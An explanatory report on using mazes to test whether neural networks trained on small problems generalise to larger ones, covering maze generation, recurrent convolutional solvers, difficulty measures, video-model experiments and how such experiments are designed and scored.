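# Mazes as a test of easy-to-hard generalisation in neural networks

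## How a maze becomes a problem for a neural network

Easy-to-hard generalisation is the ability to solve problems harder than any in the training data. Researchers study whether neural networks trained only on small problems can solve larger ones of the same kind. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the program on solved examples and gradually changes the weights until the outputs match the known answers. The weights then stay fixed, and training does not guarantee a good output on a problem unlike the examples.

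People who can solve small problems can often solve larger ones without further teaching. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) gives mazes as its example, since someone who can solve small mazes can solve much larger ones with the same search technique, given more time. Mazes have since become a common test of whether networks can do this too, partly because programs can generate as many as an experiment needs and solve each one exactly. *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025), which describes a maze-generating library of the same name, argues that mazes make an excellent testbed because finding the shortest path is a solved problem. The library takes about 2.8 milliseconds to generate a small maze, so it can generate a training set of 50,000 in a little over two minutes.

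### The maze as a graph

A maze drawing represents a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. The generator starts from a square lattice with m points on each side, in which every point is linked to its neighbours above, below, left and right. Each link is a possible passage, and the generator makes a maze by choosing which links to open and leaving the rest walled off.

The usual way to generate a maze is randomised depth-first search, which *Thinking Deeply with Recurrence* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes. At first, walls separate every point from its neighbours. The program starts at an arbitrary point, picks a random unvisited neighbour, removes the wall between the two and moves there. When it reaches a point with no unvisited neighbours, it goes back along its path to the last point that still has one, and continues until it has visited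 every point.

The open links now form a spanning tree, which is a set of links that reaches every point and contains no loop. It is easy to see why. Each removed wall joins one new point to the part already dug, so no removal can close a loop, and the program does not stop while any point is left out. A lattice of m² points therefore ends up with exactly m² − 1 open links. It also follows that only one route joins any two points, provided the walker does not double back, because two different routes between the same points would enclose a loop. *MazeNet* (2024), a paper on a related routing problem, uses the standard name for such a maze, a perfect maze. (Some later experiments open extra walls and so lose this property.)

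*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023) introduced a library that offers Wilson's algorithm as well as depth-first search for generating random trees. Wilson's algorithm builds the tree from random walks with their loops erased. Because the methods differ, describing a maze as "random" is incomplete without naming the generator.

To turn the maze into a problem, the program picks two points as start and goal, then finds the correct route between them. It can do this with breadth-first search, which visits every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal and traces the route back. *Thinking Deeply with Recurrence* used Dijkstra's algorithm, a more general shortest-path method. In a perfect maze both algorithms give the same answer, since there is only one route to find.

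### Drawing it

The networks in most of these experiments take an image as input, so the program has to draw the tree. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) works through a small case, a 5 × 5 maze. It begins as a 3 × 3 lattice with nine points and twelve links. A spanning tree opens eight of the links and leaves four closed. In the drawing, each point and each link gets its own square cell, so each side is 3 + 2 = 5 cells long.

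Of the 25 cells, the nine points and eight open links are white, and the four closed links are black. The remaining four cells sit diagonally between points, correspond to no point or link, and are black in every maze of this size. Each cell then becomes a block of 2 × 2 pixels, and a black border three pixels wide surrounds the grid, so the image measures 5 × 2 + 3 + 3 = 16 pixels on each side.

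A lattice with m points on a side gives a drawn maze with n = 2m − 1 cells on a side and an image with 2n + 6 pixels on a side.

| Lattice points per side (m) | Drawn cells per side (n) | Image pixels per side (2n + 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 24 |
| 6 | 11 | 28 |
| 7 | 13 | 32 |
| 30 | 59 | 124 |

This report uses the Maryland convention, in which an n × n maze has n cells on each side, counting both corridors and walls. Ivanitskiy and colleagues count lattice points instead, so their 5 × 5 maze is a 9 × 9 maze here. Their plain pixel image of a maze with m lattice points on each side uses one pixel per cell and adds a one-pixel outer wall, so it measures 2m + 1 pixels on a side, or 11 for the 5 × 5 maze. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, had to convert between the two conventions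 to compare their mazes with the older ones. The conventions are easy to confuse, and doing so roughly doubles or halves the apparent size of a maze.

The dataset paper's images mark the start with a red cell and the goal with a green one. The answer is a mask, a second image of the same size with a one at every pixel on the route and a zero everywhere else. The mask does not record the direction of travel, so swapping the start and goal leaves it unchanged. For each pixel, the network produces two numbers, one for "on the route" and one for "off the route", and the larger number determines the pixel's label. A 9 × 9 maze is 24 × 24 pixels, so the network makes 576 of these decisions, all at once rather than by following the route step by step.

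### Networks that accept any size

A network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a new array of numbers from the previous one. The most obvious kind of layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions. Pang and Werbos calculate in *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* that such a layer needs 160,000 weights when the input and output each have 20 × 20 positions. A worse problem for anyone interested in larger mazes is that this layer has no weights for a twenty-first row.

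Convolution removes both difficulties by using one small set of weights at every position. In its simplest form the output at row i and column j is

output(i, j) = Σ W(a, b) × input(i + a, j + b),

where the offsets a and b run over a small window around the pixel. The weight W depends on the offset and not on where in the image the window happens to lie. If the offsets run from −5 to 5, there are 121 weights in place of the 160,000. The Maryland maze networks use offsets from −1 to 1, a 3 × 3 window. They also keep many numbers at each pixel instead of one (128 in most layers), which multiplies the weights but does not tie them to any position. The window moves one pixel at a time and the layer adds a one-pixel margin round its input, so the output has the same height and width as the input. A network that consists only of such layers is fully convolutional, and it will take a 24 × 24 image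 or a 124 × 124 image without any change to its weights.

A network that can take a larger image may still fail to solve the maze in it. One obstacle is the receptive field, the part of the input that can affect a given output pixel. A single 3 × 3 layer lets a pixel depend on its immediate neighbours, and each further layer extends the reach by one pixel in every direction, so after k layers the field is 2k + 1 pixels wide. Whether a cell lies on the route can depend on a wall at the far end of the maze. Without its border, a 9 × 9 maze is 18 pixels across, and information from one corner needs 17 layers to reach the opposite one. Schwarzschild and colleagues give smaller figures, eight layers for a 9 × 9 maze and twelve for a 13 × 13 maze, but these are enough only for a pixel near the centre. A 59 × 59 maze needs 117 layers from corner to corner.

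A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so its reach is set before training starts. A recurrent network, as the term is used here, applies one block of layers repeatedly to the block's own output, and each application is an iteration. (Elsewhere, "recurrent" usually describes networks that read a sequence, such as a sentence, item by item.) Because the block uses the same weights each time, an experimenter can run the network for more iterations at test time than in training.

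The recurrent maze solver in *Thinking Deeply with Recurrence* has one layer before the recurrent block, four inside it and three after it. With r iterations, an image passes through 4 + 4r layers; the paper's term for this is effective depth. Ten iterations give an effective depth of 44 from eight distinct layers. Each iteration also extends the network's reach by four pixels, which is two drawn cells, or one step on the underlying lattice. The researchers call models of this kind deep thinking networks on the University of Maryland's *Deep Thinking* page (2021), and several later models have the abbreviation DT in their names.

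Training mazes are made with a particular size, generator and rule for placing the start and goal. A test is in-distribution if it uses new mazes made the same way, and out-of-distribution if any of these settings changes. Even an in-distribution test requires more than memorisation, because there are so many possible mazes. A 5 × 5 lattice has 557,568,000 spanning trees. Depth-first search can produce only some of them, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of the mazes in each of their training sets were duplicates. Easy-to-hard generalisation is a special case of out-of-distribution generalisation. Knutson and colleagues, who call it logical extrapolation, define it as a shift away from the training data along an intuitive scale of difficulty.

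### Early work and the 2021 data sets

In the 1990s, most neural-network research on mazes trained a network to solve one particular maze. Pang and Werbos wanted a network that could solve any maze given as input, without retraining. Their network calculated the length of the shortest path to the goal from every open square, rather than marking a route. A walker can then reach the goal by always stepping to the neighbouring square with the smallest number. Engineers call this table of distances the J function, or cost-to-go function, of dynamic programming, a method that solves a long problem by relating each state to its neighbours.

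Much of this design reappears in later work. Pang and Werbos placed an identical cell of five artificial neurons on every square, let each cell exchange signals with its four neighbours, and ran the whole grid for 20 iterations, supplying the maze afresh at each one. They trained the network on a single maze, a 5 × 5 field with three blocked squares and a wall around it. (The 5 × 5 counts all squares, open or blocked, and there is no underlying lattice.) The recurrent network learned distances accurate enough that a walker would always move in an optimal direction, while the error of a feed-forward network stopped improving after about 80 trials. Because Pang and Werbos trained and tested on the same maze, the experiment could show only that the network could represent the solution to that maze. They left new mazes to future work.

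In *Beyond Feedforward Models Trained by Backpropagation*, Ilin, Kozma and Werbos (2007) trained a network on 30 mazes and tested it on 10 unseen ones. They scored it by how often its distances pointed a walker the right way. The score on the unseen mazes reached 75 to 80 per cent with a faster training method, but stayed near the chance level of 50 per cent with the older one. They also noted that because the network's cells are identical, it can be made any size without adding weights. But all the training and test mazes were 5 × 5, so the test was in-distribution.

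The experiments that made maze size the variable came from the University of Maryland. For *Thinking Deeply with Recurrence*, in February 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues generated 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes, 9 × 9, 11 × 11 and 13 × 13, and set aside 10,000 of each size for testing. They wanted a process that works on all mazes, including harder ones than the training set contains. They distinguished this from the usual aim in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward to cross one maze and has to learn again if the maze changes.

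The group then released its data as a software package, easy-to-hard-data, which also includes chess puzzles and a task on strings of binary digits. According to PyPI's *Easy to Hard Data* page, an early version had only "small" and "large" mazes, all stored as 32 × 32 images. Later work mostly refers to version 1.0.0, released in August 2021. PyPI's *Easy to Hard Data* page (2021) lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test mazes for each odd size from 9 to 17, and 1,000 mazes, for testing only, at each odd size from 19 to 37 and at 59. This version also replaced the old mazes with new ones generated by a method that guarantees a unique solution, so results from before and after August 2021 use different data. The package is still in use, and pepy.tech's *easy-to-hard-data* page showed 23,807 downloads, including automated ones, by July 2026.

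According to Knutson and colleagues, the start in these mazes always lies at a dead end. The dataset paper does not mention this and says only that the program chooses the start and goal at random. The maze-dataset library can reproduce the package's format exactly, including the dead-end constraint, and can also turn that constraint off.

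## What makes one maze harder than another: grid size and path length

An experiment on easy-to-hard generalisation needs a way to tell which problems are harder before any network has tried them. With mazes this takes little extra work, because the program that makes and solves each maze also gives its grid size and the exact length of its path. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, chose mazes because a program can check every answer and the experimenter can vary grid size, path length and the placement of obstacles.

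### Prefix sums, chess puzzles and mazes

The Maryland data sets contain two other tasks, which show how differently researchers can grade difficulty. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of binary digits. Each output digit is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones up to and including that position, and 0 otherwise, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. A 48-digit string involves all the work of a 32-digit string plus sixteen more digits. Length and difficulty are therefore the same thing in this task, and *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) treats them that way by training on 32 digits and testing on 512.

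Chess puzzles cannot be graded by size, because the board always has 64 squares. Lichess, an online chess server, rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. The winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and after enough attempts the puzzle's rating settles. The networks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and were tested on 100,000 higher-rated ones. The ratings measure how hard the puzzles are for people. Schwarzschild and colleagues assumed that puzzles people find harder also need more computation, but conceded that the ratings may be "weak surrogates for algorithmic complexity".

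Mazes are more like prefix sums in that their size can be read off the drawing. In the same paper, a harder maze is simply a larger one, 13 × 13 after training on 9 × 9. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) also uses 9 × 9 mazes for training and raises the difficulty by size alone, to 59 × 59 and beyond. Size is a less exact measure of difficulty for mazes than for prefix sums, because a longer string always needs more digits worked out, while a larger maze still has only one route to find, which may be short.

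### What a larger grid changes

Grid size sets the maximum length of a maze's solution, but the solution can be much shorter. In a perfect maze with m lattice points on each side, the longest possible route passes through every point once. It covers m² points and the m² − 1 links between them, for a total of 2m² − 1 cells. This is 49 cells for a 9 × 9 maze (m = 5) and 1,799 cells for a 59 × 59 maze (m = 30). A single corridor that runs back and forth across the grid, row by row, reaches this limit. If the start and goal are neighbouring points with an open link between them, the solution is three cells long in a maze of any size.

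The three-cell case arises when the maze directly links the two chosen points. A maze links m² − 1 of the m²(m² − 1)/2 pairs of points, so a randomly chosen pair is linked with probability 2/m². That is 8 per cent for 9 × 9 mazes and one in 450 for 59 × 59 mazes. If the start must be a dead end, both figures roughly halve, because a dead end has only one open neighbour. A set of 1,000 mazes of size 59 × 59 should therefore include one or two whose solutions are as short as the shortest in the training set.

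The appendix to *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* notes that path lengths in its mazes are unevenly distributed. *DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks that still uses the Maryland package five years later, notes the same. An accuracy figure for "59 × 59 mazes" is therefore an average over routes of very different lengths, and it does not by itself show which routes the network failed on.

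Besides longer paths, the larger depth-first mazes in *MazeEval* (2025), a benchmark for language models, have more dead ends and more decision points, which are cells with more than two open directions. When a network reads the maze as text, a larger grid also introduces names for points that were absent from training. For this reason, *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) grades its mazes by their number of points.

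The image also grows with the maze, from 576 pixels at 9 × 9 to 15,376 at 59 × 59, almost 27 times as many. This affects exact-match accuracy, which counts a maze as solved only if every output pixel is right. Bansal and colleagues tested their networks on 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, each with 166,464 pixels, and 74 per cent were solved without error. Of the others, 20 had a single wrong pixel and none had more than seven. If errors were independent, a rate of about 1.8 per million pixels would produce this score, and the same rate would give 99.9 per cent on 9 × 9 mazes. A fall of 26 percentage points could then come from image size alone, with no change in how reliably the network labels each pixel.

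Some newer benchmarks vary grid size separately from other features of the maze. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) has one group of mazes that range from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13, with walls always on a quarter of the squares, and another that stays at 9 × 9 while the share of walls rises from zero to 45 per cent. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) has 50 mazes for each combination of seven sizes and three difficulty levels. The levels depend on the number of decision points along the route, the density of dead ends, and the total length of the wrong branches relative to the solution.

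*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) tests the effects of grid size and route length separately. It trains models on a 4 × 4 grid of points and gives them two tests on a 5 × 5 grid. The first test uses routes between opposite edges, which need four moves in the same direction, one more than a 4 × 4 grid allows. The total distance is at most five moves, which is within the training range. The second test uses points seven or eight moves apart, while points on a 4 × 4 grid are at most six moves apart. A model that passed the first test but failed the second would have a problem with long routes, not with large grids.

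### Distance across the image and steps along the route

Grid size and path length place different demands on a convolutional network. Size determines how far information must travel across the image, which is 2n − 1 pixels from one corner of an n × n maze to the opposite one. With r iterations, the recurrent maze solver from Maryland has a reach of 4r + 4 pixels, one for each layer. It therefore needs

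4r + 4 ≥ 2n − 1.

This gives four iterations for a 9 × 9 maze and 29 for a 59 × 59 maze. With fewer iterations, some walls cannot affect some output pixels, and if a pixel's correct label depends on such a wall, the network can do no better than guess. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the route.

Path length does matter for a search that spreads from the start through the open cells, like breadth-first search. *Generation of Paths in a Maze using a Deep Network without Learning* (Kulvicius, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) presents a network that performs this search without training. The source cell begins with the number 1 and every other cell with 0. Each layer replaces the number in every cell with the largest number in the 3 × 3 window around it, adds 1 at the source, and resets all wall cells to 0. After one layer, the source holds 2 and its open neighbours hold 1. Each further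 layer extends the numbered area outwards by one cell and adds 1 to every cell already in it. Once the numbers fill the maze, following them upwards leads from any cell to the source.

The number of layers this takes equals the length of the longest path from the source. Kulvicius and colleagues used 100 layers for an open 100 × 100 map with four obstacles, and 450 layers for a 101 × 101 maze. Both sizes count every cell, and diagonal moves are allowed. The two grids are almost the same size, so the difference comes from the maze's winding corridors.

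A wave of this kind in the Maryland network could advance about four pixels, or one lattice step, per iteration. The longest possible route has m² − 1 steps, so the wave would need about that many iterations in the worst case.

| Maze size (n × n) | Lattice points per side (m) | Iterations before one corner can affect the opposite one | Lattice steps on the longest possible route |
|---|---|---|---|
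| 9 × 9 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| 13 × 13 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| 59 × 59 | 30 | 29 | 899 |
| 201 × 201 | 101 | 100 | 10,200 |
| 801 × 801 | 401 | 400 | 160,800 |

The number of iterations needed for reach grows in proportion to n, while the longest route grows with n². Bansal and colleagues' network solved a 201 × 201 maze with 2,000 iterations and an 801 × 801 maze with 20,000, so both counts fall between the two columns. The network feeds the original maze back into the block through one extra layer per iteration, so 2,000 iterations amount to 5 × 2,000 + 4 = 10,004 layers. The iteration counts come from single examples and may be more than the network needed, so we can't tell from them what procedure it followed.

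Reach is the only strict limit of the two demands, because an output pixel cannot depend on information that has not reached it. Path length limits a procedure that follows the route from one end, but two waves, one from the start and one from the goal, would meet halfway and need half the steps. Kulvicius and colleagues found a similar saving on a large game map, where 500 layers were enough with three sources and 350 with nine. Dead-end filling blocks off dead ends all over the maze at once until only the route remains, so its running time depends on the wrong branches and not on the length of the route.

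Schwarzschild and colleagues found some evidence that reach matters. They tried dilated filters, which leave gaps between the pixels in the 3 × 3 window so that each layer reaches further with the same number of weights. Recurrent networks with an effective depth of 20 layers, trained on 9 × 9 mazes, solved 12.7 per cent of 13 × 13 mazes with ordinary filters and 33.6 per cent with dilated ones. With ordinary filters, these networks reach 20 pixels, but opposite corners of a 13 × 13 maze are 25 pixels apart. Reach was not the only difficulty, since networks with ordinary filters and 44 layers, more than enough to span the maze, still solved only 29.7 per cent.

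Dilated networks could fit prefix sums on strings of N digits with fewer than N layers, but ordinary networks could not. The researchers left open whether a network could learn a procedure whose running time grows only with the square root or the logarithm of the problem's size. If a network could do this for mazes, a route ten times as long would need far less than ten times the computation.

### Video models and the length of the route

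Newman and colleagues measured the effect of path length separately from that of grid size. They used two video generators, Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5, which turn a still picture and a written instruction into a clip of about five seconds. Neither model had been trained on small mazes for the experiment. The picture showed the game Frozen Lake, in which an elf must reach a gift without stepping on a lake square. The boards ranged from 4 × 4 to 10 × 10, counting every square, and lakes covered between 20 and 80 per cent of them. These are not perfect mazes, and many have several valid routes. The gift was in the far corner from the elf on some boards and on a random square on the rest.

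A video generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, so different noise produces a different clip. Newman and colleagues found that the elf's route is largely settled within the first few of these steps, so they began many clips, used a simple program to score the early routes, and finished only the two most promising. They counted a board as solved if the elf reached the gift legally in either clip. The results for Wan2.2-14B are below. The second column gives the minimum number of moves to the far corner of an N × N board, which is 2(N − 1).

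| Board | Fewest possible steps to the far corner | Success, gift in far corner | Success, gift on random square | Correlation of success with path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 6 | 100.0% | 97.2% | −0.01 |
| 6 × 6 | 10 | 27.5% | 84.2% | −0.60 |
| 8 × 8 | 14 | 7.5% | 62.2% | −0.81 |
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 0.0% | 41.2% | −0.79 |

A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear fall in success as paths lengthen, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Each correlation is across boards of one size, so size cannot explain it. The correlation vanishes at 4 × 4 because the model solved nearly every board. The share of lake squares had almost no correlation with success at any size (between −0.05 and 0.05).

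Wan2.2-14B reliably solved routes of up to nine steps, even on large boards. Its success rate fell sharply after 10 to 12 steps and was below 10 per cent from 13 steps onwards. HunyuanVideo-1.5 solved almost no routes longer than nine steps.

This threshold may depend more on the length of the clip than on the maze. Newman and colleagues suspected that five seconds was too short for the elf to walk a long route, so they chained up to three clips together, starting each new clip from the last frame of one in which the elf had made legal progress. On routes of 10 to 13 steps, the success rate was 7.3 per cent when they generated several full clips, 16.4 per cent with the early selection described above, and 67.3 per cent when they added chaining to early selection. Chaining used up to three times as much computation as selection alone, so the extra length may not account for all of the gain.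 Chaining helped much less on routes of 14 steps or more, raising success from 2.4 to 14.6 per cent, because errors built up from one clip to the next.

Path length also does not explain some of the hardest boards. The researchers designed a few "decoy" boards with the gift one square beyond a lake square, so the elf had to take a detour of four or five steps. Only 6 per cent of individual clips succeeded, and in most failures the elf went straight through the lake. On boards that were more than three-quarters lake, with a single narrow corridor of three to seven steps, 69 per cent of clips succeeded. Even an eight-step detour around a wall of lake squares had a success rate of 29 per cent. There were only a handful of boards of each kind, but the results suggest that a short route can be harder than a long one if it first leads away from the goal.

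Newer video models can also learn from solved examples supplied with the problem, without any change to their weights. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 on 9 × 9 mazes drawn as garden hedges. Gemini made fewer errors as the number of examples rose, though the improvement over no examples was statistically significant only with five. How hard a maze is for these models therefore depends partly on how the experimenter presents it.

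None of these tests has a training set of small mazes, so they don't measure whether a model can generalise from small mazes to larger ones. In *Reasoning via Video*, however, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model from the Wan2.2 family further on easy mazes only, then tested it on easy, medium and hard ones. On ordinary grid mazes, the moving marker ended at the goal in 83.3 per cent of easy cases, 41.7 per cent of medium ones and 58.3 per cent of hard ones. Before this training, the model had scored below 9 per cent at every level, so the training clearly carried over to harder mazes. The model did better on hard mazes than on medium ones, but this could be chance, as the percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests only 24 mazes per level. The levels also differ in size, number of branches and obstacles all at once, so the scores cannot show which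 of these made a maze harder.

### Continuous Thought Machines and the size of the maze

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) trained a network on mazes of one size, then tested it separately on longer routes and on larger mazes. The network, called the Continuous Thought Machine, is recurrent and runs for 75 internal steps on each maze. At each step it gathers information through attention, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others, and updates its state. It outputs a list of 100 moves (left, right, up, down or wait) instead of a mask over the image. The network receives no coordinates for the parts of the image, so it can take a larger maze without modification.

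The training set had 45,000 mazes of size 39 × 39 from the maze-dataset library, and the larger test mazes were 99 × 99. These sizes are in pixels, taken from the library's images, and include the outer wall. By the Maryland count, the mazes are 37 × 37 and 97 × 97, on lattices of 19 × 19 and 49 × 49 points.

Some routes in the training mazes were longer than 100 moves, but Darlow and colleagues trained the network on only the first 100. To test it on these longer routes, they ran it repeatedly, each time following the predicted moves as far as they were valid and moving the start to the position reached. This way, it was nearly perfect on 39 × 39 mazes for routes of any length, but its accuracy began to fall on 99 × 99 mazes. They thought this was probably because the start and goal were further apart in absolute distance.

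Differences in procedure explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Path length was the main obstacle for the video models, which handled short routes well even on large boards. For the Continuous Thought Machine, path length hardly mattered, but maze size did. However, Darlow and colleagues had divided the long routes into pieces, so no single run had to produce more moves than in training. The video model's 7.5 per cent success rate on 8 × 8 boards comes from single clips, each of which had to contain the whole route. When Newman and colleagues also divided routes into pieces, they removed much of the difficulty for routes of 10 to 13 steps.

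The two studies also enlarged the maze in different ways. Wan2.2-14B received every board as an 832 × 480 pixel image, so larger boards had smaller squares. The Continuous Thought Machine received larger images, and those of the 99 × 99 mazes had more than six times the area of any in its training set.

The kind of maze may also matter. In a perfect maze, dividing a route into pieces shortens each answer but not the search, because the correct branch at the first junction depends on where the goal is and on walls that may be on the far side of the maze. On an open Frozen Lake board, however, moving roughly towards the gift is often good enough. This would explain why chaining helped the video models so much, and it fits their failures on decoy boards, where moving towards the gift is a mistake. Settling the question would require varying size and path length independently for one network,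 with and without repeated runs.

### Search effort as a third measure

Neither grid size nor path length accounts for wrong turnings. A 20-step corridor with no branches and a 20-step route past a dozen long dead ends have the same path length, but most search methods would take longer on the second. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, therefore grade a maze by the number of operations the A* algorithm needs to solve it. A* is a search method that continues from the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. All their grids are 30 × 30, counting every cell, so size stays constant while search effort varies. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* similarly grades sudoku puzzles by how often a solver has to backtrack. It trains on puzzles below the 80th percentile (38 backtracks) and tests on those above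 it.

The effort needed to search a maze depends on the algorithm. A* uses an estimate of the distance to the goal, which saves work when the route heads towards the goal but sends the search the wrong way when the route first turns away. Breadth-first search uses no such estimate. A count of A* operations is therefore a good guide to difficulty for a network only if the network works in a similar way, and the experimenter does not know in advance whether it does.

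A network can also fail on a maze that is easy by all three measures. Palod and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm. It found a correct route in 80 per cent of new mazes from the same generator. But when they tested it on 100 grids with no walls, it solved five.

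## How a train-small, test-large experiment is designed

Most experiments that test neural networks on mazes larger than those in their training data follow a protocol that the Maryland group published in 2021 and made stricter in 2022. Each step rules out another explanation for the result, such as duplicate mazes, a network too shallow to use information from the whole image, or a lucky training run.

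### Choosing the mazes

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9 and tested them on 10,000 mazes of size 13 × 13. Because the test mazes are larger, none of them can also appear in the training set. Every image was padded to 32 × 32 pixels, the natural size of a 13 × 13 maze, so image size stayed the same between training and testing. Later tests on 59 × 59 mazes used larger images as well.

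The large mazes should play no part in training or in choosing between versions of a network. Bansal and colleagues held back 20 per cent of their 9 × 9 training mazes, and from each training run they kept the version that did best on those mazes. If they had used the large mazes for this, they would have picked whichever version happened to suit the test. Design choices are harder to keep separate from the test. For the prefix-sum task, they settled on 400 filters per layer and 30 training iterations because networks with these values solved the 512-bit test strings. The test strings therefore influenced the design, although none were used in training.

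Before moving to larger mazes, the experimenter checks that the network can solve new mazes of the training size. If it can't, a low score on larger mazes is no evidence about extrapolation. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) report that feed-forward networks with 4, 16 and 64 layers, trained on 1,000 mazes, solved none of 1,000 new ones of the same size. The Maryland networks had far more training mazes, and in 2021 both the recurrent and the feed-forward ones solved more than 97 per cent of new 9 × 9 mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained both kinds directly on 13 × 13 mazes, and both again solved more than 97 per cent. Both kinds can therefore solve 13 × 13 mazes, so a low score on them after training on 9 × 9 mazes reflects the change in size.

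A network can pass this check and still fail on larger mazes. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues compared five kinds of network. All five scored at least 99.7 per cent on new 9 × 9 mazes, but three solved no 59 × 59 mazes.

### Controls and repeated runs

The usual control is a feed-forward network with the same effective depth as the recurrent network and a nearly identical design, except that it does not reuse one block. In the 2022 experiments, the control had 124 layers to match 30 iterations of the recurrent network. Spanning a 59 × 59 maze takes only 117 layers, yet the control solved none of the mazes of that size, so having too few layers to span the maze cannot explain its failure.

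The control matches the recurrent network's depth, but not its number of weights or its computation at test time. Judging by the layer sizes, the control has about 17.7 million weights and the basic recurrent network about 0.63 million, because the control stores 30 blocks and the recurrent network stores one. Only the recurrent network can run for extra iterations at test time. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to close the gap in computation on prefix sums by training feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers. The best scores were 53 per cent on 40-digit strings and 27 per cent on 44-digit strings, and neither came from the deepest network.

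A control also needs a fair chance to train well. Bansal and colleagues trained their feed-forward maze networks at a lower learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) than the recurrent ones, and for 200 passes through the data instead of 50. Huang and colleagues tried three learning rates for their feed-forward sudoku networks, to rule out a poor setting as the cause of the low scores. These networks fit the training puzzles but still failed on new ones.

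Training starts from random weights, so the same recipe gives a different network each time. One version of the 2022 network averaged 99.9 per cent on new 9 × 9 mazes with hardly any spread, but 83 per cent on 59 × 59 mazes with a spread of 15 percentage points. A single run could therefore have scored well above or below the average on the larger mazes. Bansal and colleagues left out any run that scored below 99 per cent on its own training mazes, which removed one in five of the maze networks that receive the original maze at every iteration. They did this without looking at test scores, so it does not bias the comparison on larger mazes. However, the averages describe only successful training runs, and someone who followed the recipe once would have a lower expected score.

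The number of test mazes also affects how precise the score is. The 74 per cent score on 201 × 201 mazes comes from 100 mazes, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 65 to 82 per cent. With 10,000 mazes, the interval would extend less than one percentage point either side of the score.

### Deciding when to stop

A recurrent network gives an answer at every iteration, so the experimenter has to decide which answer to score. The simplest rule is to fix the number of iterations before the test. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead averaged the network's confidence in its labels over all pixels at each iteration, and scored the answer from the iteration with the highest average. The experimenter can apply this rule without knowing the solution, but a network can be confident and wrong.

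Bansal and colleagues applied the confidence rule only to the older networks and scored the newer ones on their plain output. For each kind of network, though, their tables report peak accuracy, taken from the iteration that did best on the test mazes. Finding that iteration requires the test solutions. If accuracy rises and then levels off, the peak is close to what a user would get by running the network for a long time. But if the network loses correct answers when it runs for too long, peak accuracy doesn't reflect that loss.

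Other stopping rules depend on the network's internal state. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) end a run when the quantity that drives each update is close to zero. Some experimenters also run a network many times from different random starts and keep one answer. Picking the most confident of 128 answers is legitimate, as long as the experimenters report how many runs they used. Counting a maze as solved when any of the 128 answers is right would be a much easier test.

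### Scoring an answer

Per-pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. It is generous, because most of a maze lies off the route and a network can score well by marking nothing. F1 avoids this by considering only the route:

F1 = 2c / (a + b),

where a is the number of cells the network marked, b is the number on the labelled route, and c is the number that are both. It is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for a blank one. Exact match requires every label to be right.

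Exact match and F1 both compare the answer with one particular route. If a maze has loops, it may be fairer to check whether the answer is a good route in itself. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, call an answer valid if it is one continuous path from start to goal that doesn't cross walls or branch, and optimal if it is also as short as possible. In a perfect maze, the valid, optimal and exact-match criteria all give the same result.

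When a maze has loops, the scoring rules can give the same answer very different scores. Chen and colleagues give an example of a maze with two 111-step routes, only one of which can be the label. Suppose such a maze has 30 × 30 cells and the two routes share 100 of their 112 cells. The rules would then score four different answers as follows.

| Answer | Cells correct | F1 | Exact match | Valid | Optimal |
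|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing marked | 87.6% | 0 | No | No | No |
| Labelled route with one cell missing | 99.9% | 0.996 | No | No | No |
| Labelled route with a detour (five cells in place of three) | 99.1% | 0.965 | No | Yes | No |
| The other 111-step route | 97.3% | 0.893 | No | Yes | Yes |

The last answer solves the maze perfectly, but per-cell accuracy and F1 both rank it below a route with a gap in it.

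### What exact match does to large mazes

If a network mislabels each pixel with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless image with P pixels is

(1 − e)^P.

The table shows the expected exact-match accuracy for three error rates.

| Maze size | Pixels | 1 error in 10,000 | 1 error in 100,000 | 1 error in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 576 | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
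| 59 × 59 | 15,376 | 21% | 86% | 98% |
| 201 × 201 | 166,464 | 0% | 19% | 85% |

In the middle column, the network's score falls from 99 to 19 per cent even though it labels pixels equally well at every size. A plot of those scores would look like a failure to extrapolate.

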